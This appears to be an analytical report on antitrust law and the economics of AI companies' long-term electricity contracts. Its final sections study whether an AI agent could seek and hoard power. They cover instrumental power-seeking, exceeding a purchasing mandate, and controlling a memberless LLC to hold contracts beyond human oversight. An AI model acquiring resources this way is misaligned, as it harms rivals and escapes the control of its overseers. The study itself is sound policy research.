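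The most suspicious purchase was a large site on the Saguenay River in Canada, which Alcoa bought in 1925, around the time that potential competitors were talking to the owner about using power from the same river. Alcoa built a dam there but sold the electricity to others and never used it to make aluminum. The company said it had planned to use the site, but had later bought a share of another power station upstream. The trial judge believed this explanation, and Hand found it plausible enough to accept.

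This standard strongly favors hyperscalers. Their demand is so hard to forecast that almost any purchase could reflect an honest belief about future needs. To show otherwise, a government would probably need internal documents in which the company discussed its rivals' lack of electricity as a reason to buy.

Alcoa still lost, because Hand found that it had over 90% of the market for new aluminum and had illegally kept its monopoly by repeatedly expanding before anyone else could enter. It was ready "to face every newcomer with new capacity already geared into a great organization". Innocent purchases of inputs can therefore be part of an unlawful monopoly over the product. But later courts have been much less willing to condemn a company just for expanding, and no hyperscaler has close to 90% of the market for computing.

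### US law on long contracts and overbuying

The leading US case on long fuel contracts is *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961). Tampa Electric, a Florida utility, had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. Before the first delivery, the supplier said the contract was illegal and refused to honor it. The contract could have harmed other coal companies by denying them the chance to sell to that station.

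The lower courts agreed with the supplier. They looked at peninsular Florida, where the contract covered more coal than everyone else there used. The Supreme Court looked instead at the area where the supplier and its competitors mined and sold coal. About 700 companies operated there, and the contract accounted for less than 1% of the market. The Court upheld the contract and noted that a utility has good reasons to want an assured supply of fuel.

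The case requires a court to identify the product and area in which companies really compete, and then to decide whether the contract closes off a substantial share of that market. A 20-year term is not automatically too long. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court said that exclusive contracts usually have to close off roughly 40% or 50% of a market to violate the Sherman Act's rule on agreements. Google's contracts with Constellation cover about 2% of PJM's supply and 12% of the existing reactors that were open to a long contract, both well below that level.

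A rival would also have trouble using Section 3 of the Clayton Act, the statute the coal supplier used, because it covers deals in which a buyer agrees not to use a competitor's goods. If a hyperscaler got a plant owner to promise not to supply other AI companies, the restriction would be on the seller, so the rival would have to rely on the Sherman Act.

*Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007) is more relevant because the alleged victim was a rival buyer. Ross-Simmons ran a sawmill in the Pacific Northwest that cut alder. It said Weyerhaeuser, which bought about 65% of the region's alder, had driven it out of business by paying too much for logs and buying more than it needed. A jury awarded $26 million, which the trial court tripled, as US competition law requires.

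The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. It held that a company claiming harm from a rival's high bids must prove that the bids raised the rival's costs so much that the rival sold its own product at a loss, and that the rival had a dangerous probability of earning that loss back later. The Court wanted to avoid punishing ordinary competition for inputs. It gave several innocent reasons for buying too much, including protection against future shortages, which is the reason a hyperscaler would give.

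This test is very hard to meet with electricity. Suppose the company in the earlier example has $700 of other costs for each $1,000 of computing it sells. It could bid $290 per megawatt-hour, almost four times the usual price, without selling at a loss.

The test could also miss the case in which overbuying worked. The unneeded power added $18.75 to the cost of producing each unit of computing, so the company was still selling at a large profit. Salop and Scheffman's main point was that raising rivals' costs, unlike predatory pricing, doesn't require a company to lose money first. A test for losses is therefore a poor way to detect it. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) applies their model to overbuying inputs, but the Supreme Court chose the test it already used for predatory pricing.

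The Court's choice has a good justification. Every purchase of a scarce input makes it a little more expensive for others, and a judge can't easily tell whether a buyer wants the input for its own use or wants to keep it from rivals. If courts punished high bids, companies might stop making them, and plant owners would have less reason to expand. The drawback is that some companies will profit from excluding rivals and go unpunished.

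A rival might have a better chance with a broader monopolization claim that combines unused power, unused connections and exclusive clauses, but it would still have to show harm to customers. The law professor Wesley Liebeler wrote in a reply to Krattenmaker and Salop that, by the 1980s, private plaintiffs usually lost unless they could show injury to competition in the market as well as to themselves.

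### European law on long energy contracts

The European Commission has been stricter, but in cases about sellers. It was concerned that the long contracts of Distrigas, the dominant gas supplier in Belgium, left too few customers for other suppliers to compete for. In 2007, Distrigas promised that, on average, 70% of the gas it supplied to industrial users and electricity producers would return to the market each year. It also agreed not to sign new contracts longer than five years with those customers, except for new power plants.

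A 2010 decision on EDF, the dominant electricity company in France, was similar. EDF promised to let competitors bid for an average of 65% of the electricity it had contracted to large business customers each year. It limited new contracts to five years unless the customer could leave for free, and it dropped restrictions on resale. Both cases ended with binding promises and without a formal finding that the company had broken the law.

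The companies shut out in these cases were rival sellers of gas and electricity, whereas a data center that can't find power is a buyer competing with other buyers. A regulator could still adapt the Commission's reasoning by asking how much supply becomes available to buyers each year, rather than how much demand becomes available to sellers.

If a hyperscaler held many 20-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, only 5% of the output would open up to other buyers each year, far below 65% or 70%. But European law imposes special duties only on dominant companies, and no hyperscaler dominates the purchase of electricity. The exception for new power plants would also protect many power purchase agreements.

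### Whether a contract avoids the review that a purchase would face

A hyperscaler that wanted a reactor's output could try to buy the reactor instead of signing a PPA. It would then need several approvals in advance:

- Buyers have to notify the US competition agencies of most acquisitions worth more than roughly $130 million, and wait before completing them.
- Section 203 of the Federal Power Act requires a regulated electricity company to get FERC's approval before it sells facilities under FERC's jurisdiction worth more than $10 million. FERC considers the effects on competition, rates and regulation.
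- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve the transfer of a reactor's license.

These reviews can change a deal. When Constellation bought Calpine, a large owner of gas plants, it had to agree to sell several power plants to satisfy FERC and the Department of Justice. The agencies were concerned that the combined company, as a seller, could raise electricity prices. Google's contracts with Constellation cover about as much capacity as some large acquisitions, but an ordinary PPA doesn't transfer ownership of a plant and generally doesn't trigger these reviews.

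There are exceptions. If a contract lets the buyer decide when a plant runs, FERC may treat it as a transfer of control. Such contracts are common for some gas plants, but a nuclear owner normally keeps control of its reactor. If a company acquires contracts by buying the company that holds them, the competition agencies can review the purchase like any other acquisition.

A contract also remains subject to the Sherman Act after the parties sign it, but a challenge may come late. The agencies may not know the terms, and by the time a rival complains, the buyer may have built a data center that depends on the power. A court would be reluctant to cancel the contract at that point, although it could strike out an exclusivity clause and leave the sale of electricity in place.

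Merger review might not offer much more protection in practice. A hyperscaler's purchase of a power plant would be a vertical merger, one between a supplier and its customer. Majure and Sfekas (2025), in *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis?*, note that the US agencies have lost a series of such cases. They think one possible reason is that the government relied too heavily on the technical details of models such as raising rivals' costs. The more important difference between a merger and a PPA is probably that companies must disclose their plans in a merger filing before the deal closes, while a PPA can stay mostly secret for 20 years.

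### A checklist for an ordinary PPA

The table applies these ideas to a typical contract. A hyperscaler buys 500 MW from an existing reactor in PJM for 20 years to supply data centers it is building in the region. The reactor's output goes through the grid.

| Question | Answer for this contract | What would be more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Does the seller promise to refuse other buyers? | No. It only commits the 500 MW. | A ban on supplying other AI companies, or a right to match any offer they make |
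| Does the buyer need the power? | Yes, once its data centers open. | Large unused amounts after several years, with nothing under construction |
| Can others use what the buyer doesn't? | Yes. The seller puts it on the market. | An idle grid connection, or a plant that stops generating |
| How much of the market does it cover? | About 0.25% of PJM's supply, and 2% of the existing reactors open to long contracts. | 40% or more of the supply that rivals could realistically use |
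| Does it add new supply? | No, unless the reactor would otherwise have closed. | Many contracts for existing output and none for new plants |
| What does a rival lose? | A good price, if it can get power elsewhere. | Years of delay after it has bought its chips |
| Could the buyer then charge more for computing? | Probably not, because other hyperscalers compete with it. | A large share of the computing market |
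| When does the power become available again? | After 20 years. | Options to extend at a price fixed today |

The long term and the lack of new supply count slightly against this contract, but neither US nor European authorities would have much reason to challenge it.

Suppose the hyperscaler also paid the reactor's owner not to sell to any other AI company. Buying the 500 MW would be as defensible as before, but the extra promise would need its own justification. If the owner had only one reactor, rivals could buy from other plants, and a court might see little harm. If it owned half of the reactors still open to long contracts, the promise would close off half of that market, and a rival would have a serious case if it could convince the court that electricity from other kinds of plants was not a good enough substitute.

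## Judging whether rivals can get power another way

A company that ties up electricity to hurt its rivals loses money if they can get other power for slightly more, but it can profit if they have to wait years. A rival that can't get grid power where it wants to build can generate its own, accept interruptions, build somewhere else, or rent compute from a company that already has power. Most of these options cost more than ordinary grid power, so whether a rival can use them depends partly on how much it can afford to pay.

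### Why expensive power rarely stops a rival

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million MWh. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that costs $701 million.

The chips and buildings cost far more. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that OpenAI has committed more than $150 billion to Oracle for two sites with a combined 2.7 GW of servers. That is about $56 billion per gigawatt, or $11 billion a year if the contracts run for five years. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimate in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that a company renting out AI servers can earn a similar amount, $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt.

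The table assumes that the $11 billion includes electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour.

| Price of electricity | Electricity per year | Total cost of compute per year | Electricity's share | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 per MWh | $0.70 billion | $11.0 billion | 6% | – |
| $160 per MWh | $1.40 billion | $11.7 billion | 12% | 6% |
| $200 per MWh | $1.75 billion | $12.1 billion | 15% | 10% |

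Cooling adds to the electricity that a gigawatt of servers needs, but data centers rarely run at their maximum, so the errors from ignoring these two facts partly cancel out.

Doubling the price of electricity adds about 6% to the cost of compute. This could hurt a company that rents out servers at a thin margin if its competitors still pay $80, but it would hardly matter to an AI developer that earns several times what its compute costs.

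Getting power a year late costs a data center's owner much more than paying double for electricity that year. If a one-gigawatt data center opens a year late, its owner loses $11 billion in revenue and saves only $0.7 billion on electricity. The difference would cover the extra cost of double-priced electricity for about 15 years. Chips that are already in a warehouse also lose one year of their five-year working life. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet loses less, because it can delay the order.

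Companies pay for their own power plants because bringing a data center online sooner can earn back the cost. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant for 1 GW of servers costs about $5 billion. They calculate that a leading AI developer could earn that back in 20 days, assuming revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt. This is a best case, and it comes from a firm that sells data on the industry. If the servers are rented out at the ordinary price, the plant pays for itself if it brings the data center online about six months sooner.

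### Generating power on site

The best-known example is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, xAI brought the 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The company rented gas turbines and truck-mounted engines instead of waiting for the utility. After the site got a grid connection, the generators could serve as backup.

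Only a limited number of generators are available to rent, so most companies have to order new ones:

- Large gas turbines take five years or more to arrive, according to Spencer and Singh (2026) in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the IEA. Holbrook and colleagues say the first free delivery slots are after 2030. A buyer can take over someone else's slot and get a turbine within a couple of years, but in one deal this cost 46% more than the original price once all costs were included.
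- Smaller turbines took 12–36 months at the end of 2025, plus a few weeks to install the quickest models.
- Piston engines that burn gas took 15–24 months. The larger ones can take another ten months to install.
- Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take only weeks to install after delivery. They cost about twice as much per megawatt as engines.

Well-connected buyers can do better than these averages. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant with more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Eleven months later, the campus was about to start operating.

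One company would also find it hard to buy up all this equipment. By September 2026, 22 manufacturers had each won orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Some speculators have reserved turbines without a site for them, but a company that wanted to block rivals would have to reserve engines and fuel cells too.

On-site power costs more than it first appears because a data center needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Spencer and Singh estimate that a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators to match the grid's reliability. Suppose it has 1.3 GW of engines at $1,850 per kilowatt and uses 70% of its maximum power on average, or 6.13 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. The engines cost $2.4 billion, or $227 million a year over 20 years at 7% interest, which is $37 per MWh. Gas at $4 per million British thermal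 units adds about $34, for a total of $71 before maintenance. The same calculation gives about $96 for fuel cells, not counting the cost of replacing their stacks of cells every five or six years.

Spencer and Singh's own estimates for turbines are higher. If the turbines are available only 85% of the time, power as reliable as the grid's costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. But even at $200, the total cost of compute rises by only about 10%.

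Forecasters disagree about how much on-site power companies will build. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation worldwide by 2030 and doubts that building it is always faster than getting a grid connection at large scale. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) predict in *US Grid Constraints* that on-site plants will power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Holbrook and colleagues, who work for the same firm, count 75 GW of binding equipment orders but expect only about 3 GW of servers to be running on such power by the end of 2026. The orders are good evidence that companies are serious about on-site power, but there is not yet proof that most of these plants can run on schedule.

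### Solar power, interruptions, other places and rented compute

Solar panels with batteries need no gas pipeline and make air permitting much easier. Crusoe, a data center developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have run a small data center in Nevada this way since June 2025. It has 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

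A gigawatt version would need batteries to cover 16 hours a day if the sun supplied enough power for the other eight. That takes 16,000 MWh of storage, about 250 times as much as the Nevada site has. The panels would have to produce at least 3 GW while the sun was out, and more to allow for cloudy days.

Accepting interruptions is much cheaper. Ostrovsky writes that if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, during peak demand, the US grid would have room for another 76 GW. For one data center, that cut equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, which would cost about $28 million per gigawatt at the rental price used above. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University estimate that the grid could take on roughly 100 GW without new power plants or lines.

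These are national totals, so a particular substation may not have spare capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also expect contracts and regulation to slow the use of interruptible service. But AI companies are already relaxing their reliability standards. Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows for 88 hours of downtime a year. Accepting more downtime also makes on-site power cheaper, because the plant needs fewer spare generators.

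A rival can also build somewhere else, though popular places have their own queues. In January 2026, large users in Texas were asking to connect more than 230 GW, while the state's record peak demand was 85 GW. Most of those projects will probably never open, but they still slow down grid connection studies. Industrial users in the European Union pay about $150 per megawatt-hour on average. Paying that instead of $80 would raise the cost of compute by less than 6%. Delay is a bigger problem than price, since grid connections take five to ten years in many jurisdictions.

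A company doesn't have to find all its power in one place. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a plan for training one model with 10 GW spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to this.

Plentiful electricity is a poor substitute for advanced chips. China may have 400 GW of spare generating capacity by 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China vs U.S.*, but US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips there. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

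Renting compute is the quickest option if someone has servers to spare, because the power is already connected. It is also normal in this industry, where OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the capacity that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are adding. But the company with spare servers may be the one that tied up the power. If no other owner had capacity to offer, that company could refuse to rent to a competitor or charge a very high price.

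The table combines these figures. The estimates for engines and fuel cells leave out maintenance.

| Option | Time to first power | Cost per MWh | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented gas generators | About 4 months at Colossus | Varies with the rental | Few generators to rent; air permits |
| New gas engines | About 16–34 months; 11 in Shackelford County | About $71 | Air permits and pipelines |
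| New large turbines | 5 years or more; about 2 with a resold slot, plus construction | $180–220 if they are unreliable | Factory capacity |
| Fuel cells | Weeks after delivery | About $96 | Cost; little experience at this scale |
| Solar with batteries | No gigawatt-scale example yet | Depends on land, sunshine and storage | Land and storage |
| Accepting interruptions | When local lines have room outside peak hours | Grid price, plus about $3 in lost computing | Local lines and the utility's rules |
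| Another region or country | 5–10 years for many new connections | $60 in parts of the US; $150 in the EU | Queues and export controls |
| Renting compute | At once, if servers are free | Part of the rental price | The owner may be a competitor |

### Permits, pipelines and local refusal

A gas plant needs an air permit. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant in a year generally goes through a full review, with computer modeling and public comment. Regulators are supposed to decide within a year of receiving a complete application. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. Northern Virginia's limit is 100 tons because its air already fails a federal standard, so the same equipment would reach it at about 104 MW. On-site gas is therefore harder to permit in Northern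 Virginia, where many data center companies want to build, than in most places.

xAI partly avoided this problem by putting the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi. The state let the company run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Few companies will find such a convenient border, and local residents have reason to object. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near the first Colossus after xAI installed turbines there.

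Project Jupiter in New Mexico, one of the two sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI, had trouble with its permits and its pipeline. The developer applied in November 2025 for permits for two gas plants, each just under the 250-ton emissions threshold. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. The state's supreme court paused the new permit proceeding in August and refused in September to lift the pause.

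The pipeline company still had no approved route when it missed its August deadline. It now aims to deliver gas in February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full supply in mid-2028. A company with enough money can buy a different generator within months, but it can't speed up decisions by courts or pipeline regulators.

Pipelines are easier to build in Texas because routes within the state don't need federal approval. Even there, a landowner who refuses to sell access can force a private pipeline to go around. On-site plants also need transformers. Spencer and Singh put the average wait at two to three years, while NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says four to five. A company with its own generators may therefore still have to wait for the same equipment as a utility.

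Some communities don't want a data center at any price. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. Such votes limit large and small companies alike, but they favor a company that has already built there. If a county bans new data centers, the owner of an existing one is protected from local rivals without signing a contract.

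### Whether power or chips limit AI growth

If AI companies are short of chips, a rival with plenty of electricity may not have the chips to use it. Control of power would then matter less. Companies and researchers disagree about whether the shortage of chips or of power is worse.

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted by the website OrbDoc. He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. About a month later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called energy "the key bottleneck". Anthropic had warned earlier that year that US AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country's energy system wasn't ready.

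Nadella's remark is strong evidence that a powerful company can have chips and nowhere to put them. But it describes one company at one time, and a shortage of finished buildings can come from slow construction as well as a lack of electricity. Huang has an interest in encouraging others to build more power plants, because Nvidia sells the chips that would use their electricity.

Epoch AI has become less worried about power. In 2025, its researchers warned that AI supercomputers might run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By that December, Epoch AI had published an article arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. In a July 2026 guide, Ostrovsky similarly argues that energy is cheap compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for gas turbines, solar power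 or flexible use of the grid. This is a convincing argument that companies will find power eventually, but a less convincing one that a particular building will have it next year.

The newest evidence suggests that both chips and power are scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Spencer and Singh expect a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least late 2027, and cite estimates that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centers alone to grow by 21 GW in 2026, and forecast that the US grid will have no spare generating capacity by 2027. NYU DRI says nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, although Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call such headlines overblown.

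Nadella and Epoch AI can therefore both be right. A company can have idle chips because one building is late, even while the industry as a whole is short of chips. Tying up power mainly hurts rivals with idle chips, because a rival still waiting for chips can use that time to arrange its power.

### How long a lock-up could last

Suppose one company has taken all the spare grid capacity in a region, and a well-funded rival has no power there. If the rival can rent generators and get a permit quickly, it might be running in four months to a year. If it has to order engines, delivery and installation take about 16 to 34 months, provided it arranges the permit and pipeline at the same time. Project Jupiter's timeline is consistent with this, with about 18 months from the first permit application to the first expected gas and two and a half years to full supply.

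A lock-up would therefore probably last one to three years against a rival that can afford a $5 billion power plant for each gigawatt of servers. That is long enough to seriously harm a rival that has already bought its chips. A rival that can't finance a plant may have to wait five to ten years for grid power or rent compute from someone else.

The rival may also have plenty of warning. Constellation's mid-2026 contracts don't start before 2029, so a company that ordered engines now could have them running before then. A full substation is a greater threat to a rival because it can stop a data center that is ready to open today. To keep a well-funded rival out for much longer than three years, the holder would also have to reserve generators from many manufacturers, suitable sites in other regions, and most of the compute available to rent.

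## Judging whether an AI agent could lawfully hold such contracts

So far, the buyers have been companies run by people. An AI agent might want to reserve power for the same reasons they do, and it might manage this without breaking any rule it follows. The argument has five steps:

1. With more compute, an agent can do more toward almost any large goal.
2. Compute needs electricity, so long-term electricity contracts are useful to the agent.
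3. Buying electricity is not lying, theft, force or breaking a promise.
4. The agent's side constraints forbid only those kinds of action.
5. Its side constraints therefore allow it to buy all the electricity it can.

The first two steps give the agent a motive to hold the contracts and the rest give it permission, but it would still need a way to sign and pay for them.

### Why an agent might want the power

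*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract this. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess robot, which nobody would design to want energy or matter but which could play better chess with more of both. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) extends the list of resources to money, compute and infrastructure, as well as energy.

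Carlsmith also describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight. They had no use for the ramps, but they learned to take them and lock them away so the seekers couldn't use them to get past the hiders' defenses.

Locking up a ramp in hide-and-seek to keep it from the other team resembles buying power to keep it from a rival. But one team's gain in hide-and-seek is the other's loss, and locking up a ramp takes almost no effort. Only an agent with rivals has a reason to exclude others. An agent trying to cure a disease gains nothing if another buyer's chips sit idle, and might even be worse off.

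The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that writers on AI power-seeking are too quick to infer from power's usefulness that agents will seek it. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He concludes that the leading arguments don't show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

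That objection works well against predictions of catastrophe, but it is weaker here. Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing a bank but not from earning a salary, and signing a power contract is much more like earning a salary, so an agent with ordinary scruples could sign one without hesitation. It would probably keep buying until the next megawatt cost more than it was worth to the agent's goals, and with some goals it might buy a great deal of power before then.

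Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. One result is a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. A 20-year contract at a fixed price leaves less to chance, so this result gives some support to the idea that an agent would buy power before it needs it, but much weaker support to the idea that it would buy all the power on offer.

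### Whether ordinary moral rules permit it

Side constraints belong to deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system could follow a respectable version of deontology and still be dangerous. Most of his examples involve an AI that has concluded it is wrong to create new people. In one, the AI permissibly acquires a large share of the resources that civilization depends on and refuses to sell them at affordable prices.

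D'Alessandro raises a similar problem for libertarian theories, which give great weight to property rights. Many libertarians agree that someone who buys up all of a scarce vital resource should lose some of those rights, but he doubts that they have a principle that would prevent a catastrophe and leave strong rights in place. His cases show that a short list of prohibitions can permit a lock-up, but not that one is likely.

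An AI agent can break a promise by buying electricity. An agent that works for a company spends the company's money within limits it has accepted, and it breaks that commitment if it buys 2,000 MW when its instructions cover 500 MW. An honest agent can therefore buy "all it can" only if its instructions are vague, it persuades people to widen them, or it has money of its own.

An agent's designers could also add a rule about excluding others. The difficulty is finding one that stops a lock-up without stopping ordinary trade.

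| Extra rule | Would it stop a lock-up? | Cost to ordinary business |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave less for others to buy | Yes | Very high. It forbids almost any purchase of something scarce, including one 500 MW contract. |
| Never buy in order to exclude others | Only if exclusion is the aim | Low |
| Release power or a connection after four unused years if someone else will pay for it | Only if the agent leaves it unused | Moderate, mostly for companies whose data centers are late |
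| Get human approval for anything above a set total | Yes, if the people refuse | Some delay |

The rule about aims has the same weakness as the test in the Alcoa case, which allowed a company to buy whatever it honestly believed it would need. That test works for an aluminum company because it can sell only so much aluminum. An agent that can use any amount of compute has no such limit, so it could buy every available megawatt and truthfully say that it needed them all.

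Such an agent might also fill every building with chips, so a rule about unused power wouldn't stop it. A limit on the total power it could contract for would stop it, although any particular number is arbitrary.

Risk makes these rules harder to write. D'Alessandro notes that an AI forbidden to take any chance of causing serious harm could do nothing at all, while any cutoff can be criticized as too high or too low. Suppose each contract has a 5% chance of leaving some rival without power for a year, and the rule allows risks of up to 10%. The agent could sign ten such contracts, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one rival goes without power is about 40%. The rule therefore has to apply to the combined risk of everything the agent holds.

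### Whether a duty to follow the law would stop it

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to act illegally, even when the people they work for tell them to. It favors law over a developer's own values as a source of constraints, because laws come from a more legitimate process and courts can settle disputes about them, but it doesn't hold that law should be the only constraint.

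A law-following agent would refuse to fix prices with other buyers or lie to a utility about its plans. But it would probably sign one ordinary power purchase agreement after another, because US competition law sets few limits on a buyer that uses the electricity it buys.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule. Given the Weyerhaeuser decision, the agent would predict that a court would allow most overbuying. They would not let the agent's prediction rely on bribing a judge or illegally hiding evidence. By the same reasoning, an agent should not treat a doubtful exclusivity clause as lawful just because the contract is secret and no rival will read it.

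The agent could instead follow the law's purpose. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, which follows the words of a statute, or a purposivist, which follows its purpose. Because competition law exists to protect competition, a purposivist agent might refuse to hold an idle 500 MW grid connection that a rival needed, even if no court would order it to give the connection up.

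If the agent applied this approach to every purchase, its company would lose electricity to competitors whose buyers refuse only what courts forbid. The agent's developer would also be setting competition policy for every customer without a vote or a court ruling. It seems more reasonable to apply the approach only to exclusivity clauses and long-idle connections, where refusing does little harm to an honest company.

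### What the holder would need

Suppose an agent wants 500 MW from an existing reactor at $80 per megawatt-hour, and the reactor produces 92% of its maximum over the year:

500 MW × 8,760 hours × 92% = 4.03 million MWh

4.03 million MWh × $80 = $322 million a year

That comes to about $6.4 billion over 20 years. The agent would also need chips and buildings to turn the electricity into compute. Renting 500 MW of AI servers costs $5–6 billion a year at the prices given earlier.

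One such contract is far too small to create a chokepoint. A buyer would need about 8,800 MW, at $5.7 billion a year, to hold 40% of the PJM reactor capacity that was still open to long contracts before Google signed. A hyperscaler could afford this, but few other buyers could.

Money isn't the only requirement. The holder needs:

- a legal person to sign the contract and be liable under it;
- authority to commit that person's money;
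- collateral, in case it walks away from the contract;
- a seller willing to depend on this buyer for 20 years, and to accept any later transfer of the contract;
- a site, permits and a grid connection;
- several years of waiting before deliveries start.

A company that already buys power has most of these, so an agent would find it much easier to work through such a company than to start from nothing.

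### Whether an AI system can be a party to a contract

US law generally treats a computer program as a tool of the person or company using it, so an AI agent has no property or debts of its own. If a company lets an agent place orders and the agent agrees to a purchase, the company owes the money. State laws on electronic transactions allow this even if no employee looked at the deal.

Some states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee has probably joined them. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed its bill, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts it as passed. However, The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late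 June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2.

Legislators have given different reasons for opposing AI personhood. An Idaho bill sponsor said she didn't want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences", according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. Ohio's proposal aims to stop people from escaping blame by saying "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

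These laws deny personhood to the AI system, but a company that follows an AI system's instructions is still a legal person. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, describes how software might use this. A limited liability company (LLC) can own property and sign contracts, and its members write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. The method has three steps:

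1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that makes the company act as the software directs.
3. The person leaves, so the company has no members and the software controls it.

Lawyers disagree about whether this works. Model legislation that many states have used dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member, and part of the dispute is whether an operating agreement can override that rule. Bayern (2019) replies that a company with no members differs little from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He adds that a memberless company permitted in one state can probably operate in the others, because states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he says the idea works without any change in the law.

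In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) accepts that Bayern's method works but considers it dangerous. No court is known to have ruled on a company of this kind, so a reactor owner would take a large legal risk by signing a 20-year contract with one.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further than the laws already in force. Besides barring AI personhood, the bill as introduced would stop AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. That would make Bayern's method much harder to use in Ohio, though perhaps not for a company formed elsewhere.

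O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without personhood, so an agent could break the law but couldn't hold a contract. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law, including Spanish law, offers precedents for this status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) considers two fuller kinds of status, a fictional personhood like a corporation's and a legal identity like an individual's. Either might eventually let an AI system sign contracts for itself, but US law currently provides neither.

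### Three ways an agent could be involved

| | It advises a company's buyers | It directs a company through people | It has its own legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | An employee who has weighed the advice | An employee or director who usually accepts the agent's choice | The entity, on the software's instructions |
| Whose credit supports the contract | The company's | The company's | The entity's own |
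| Who can stop a purchase | Buyers, managers and the board | The board and the owners, if they look | The seller, banks and courts |
| Who holds the contract | The company | The company | The entity |
| Closeness to present practice | Nearest | Further, but possible in stages | Furthest, and untested in court |

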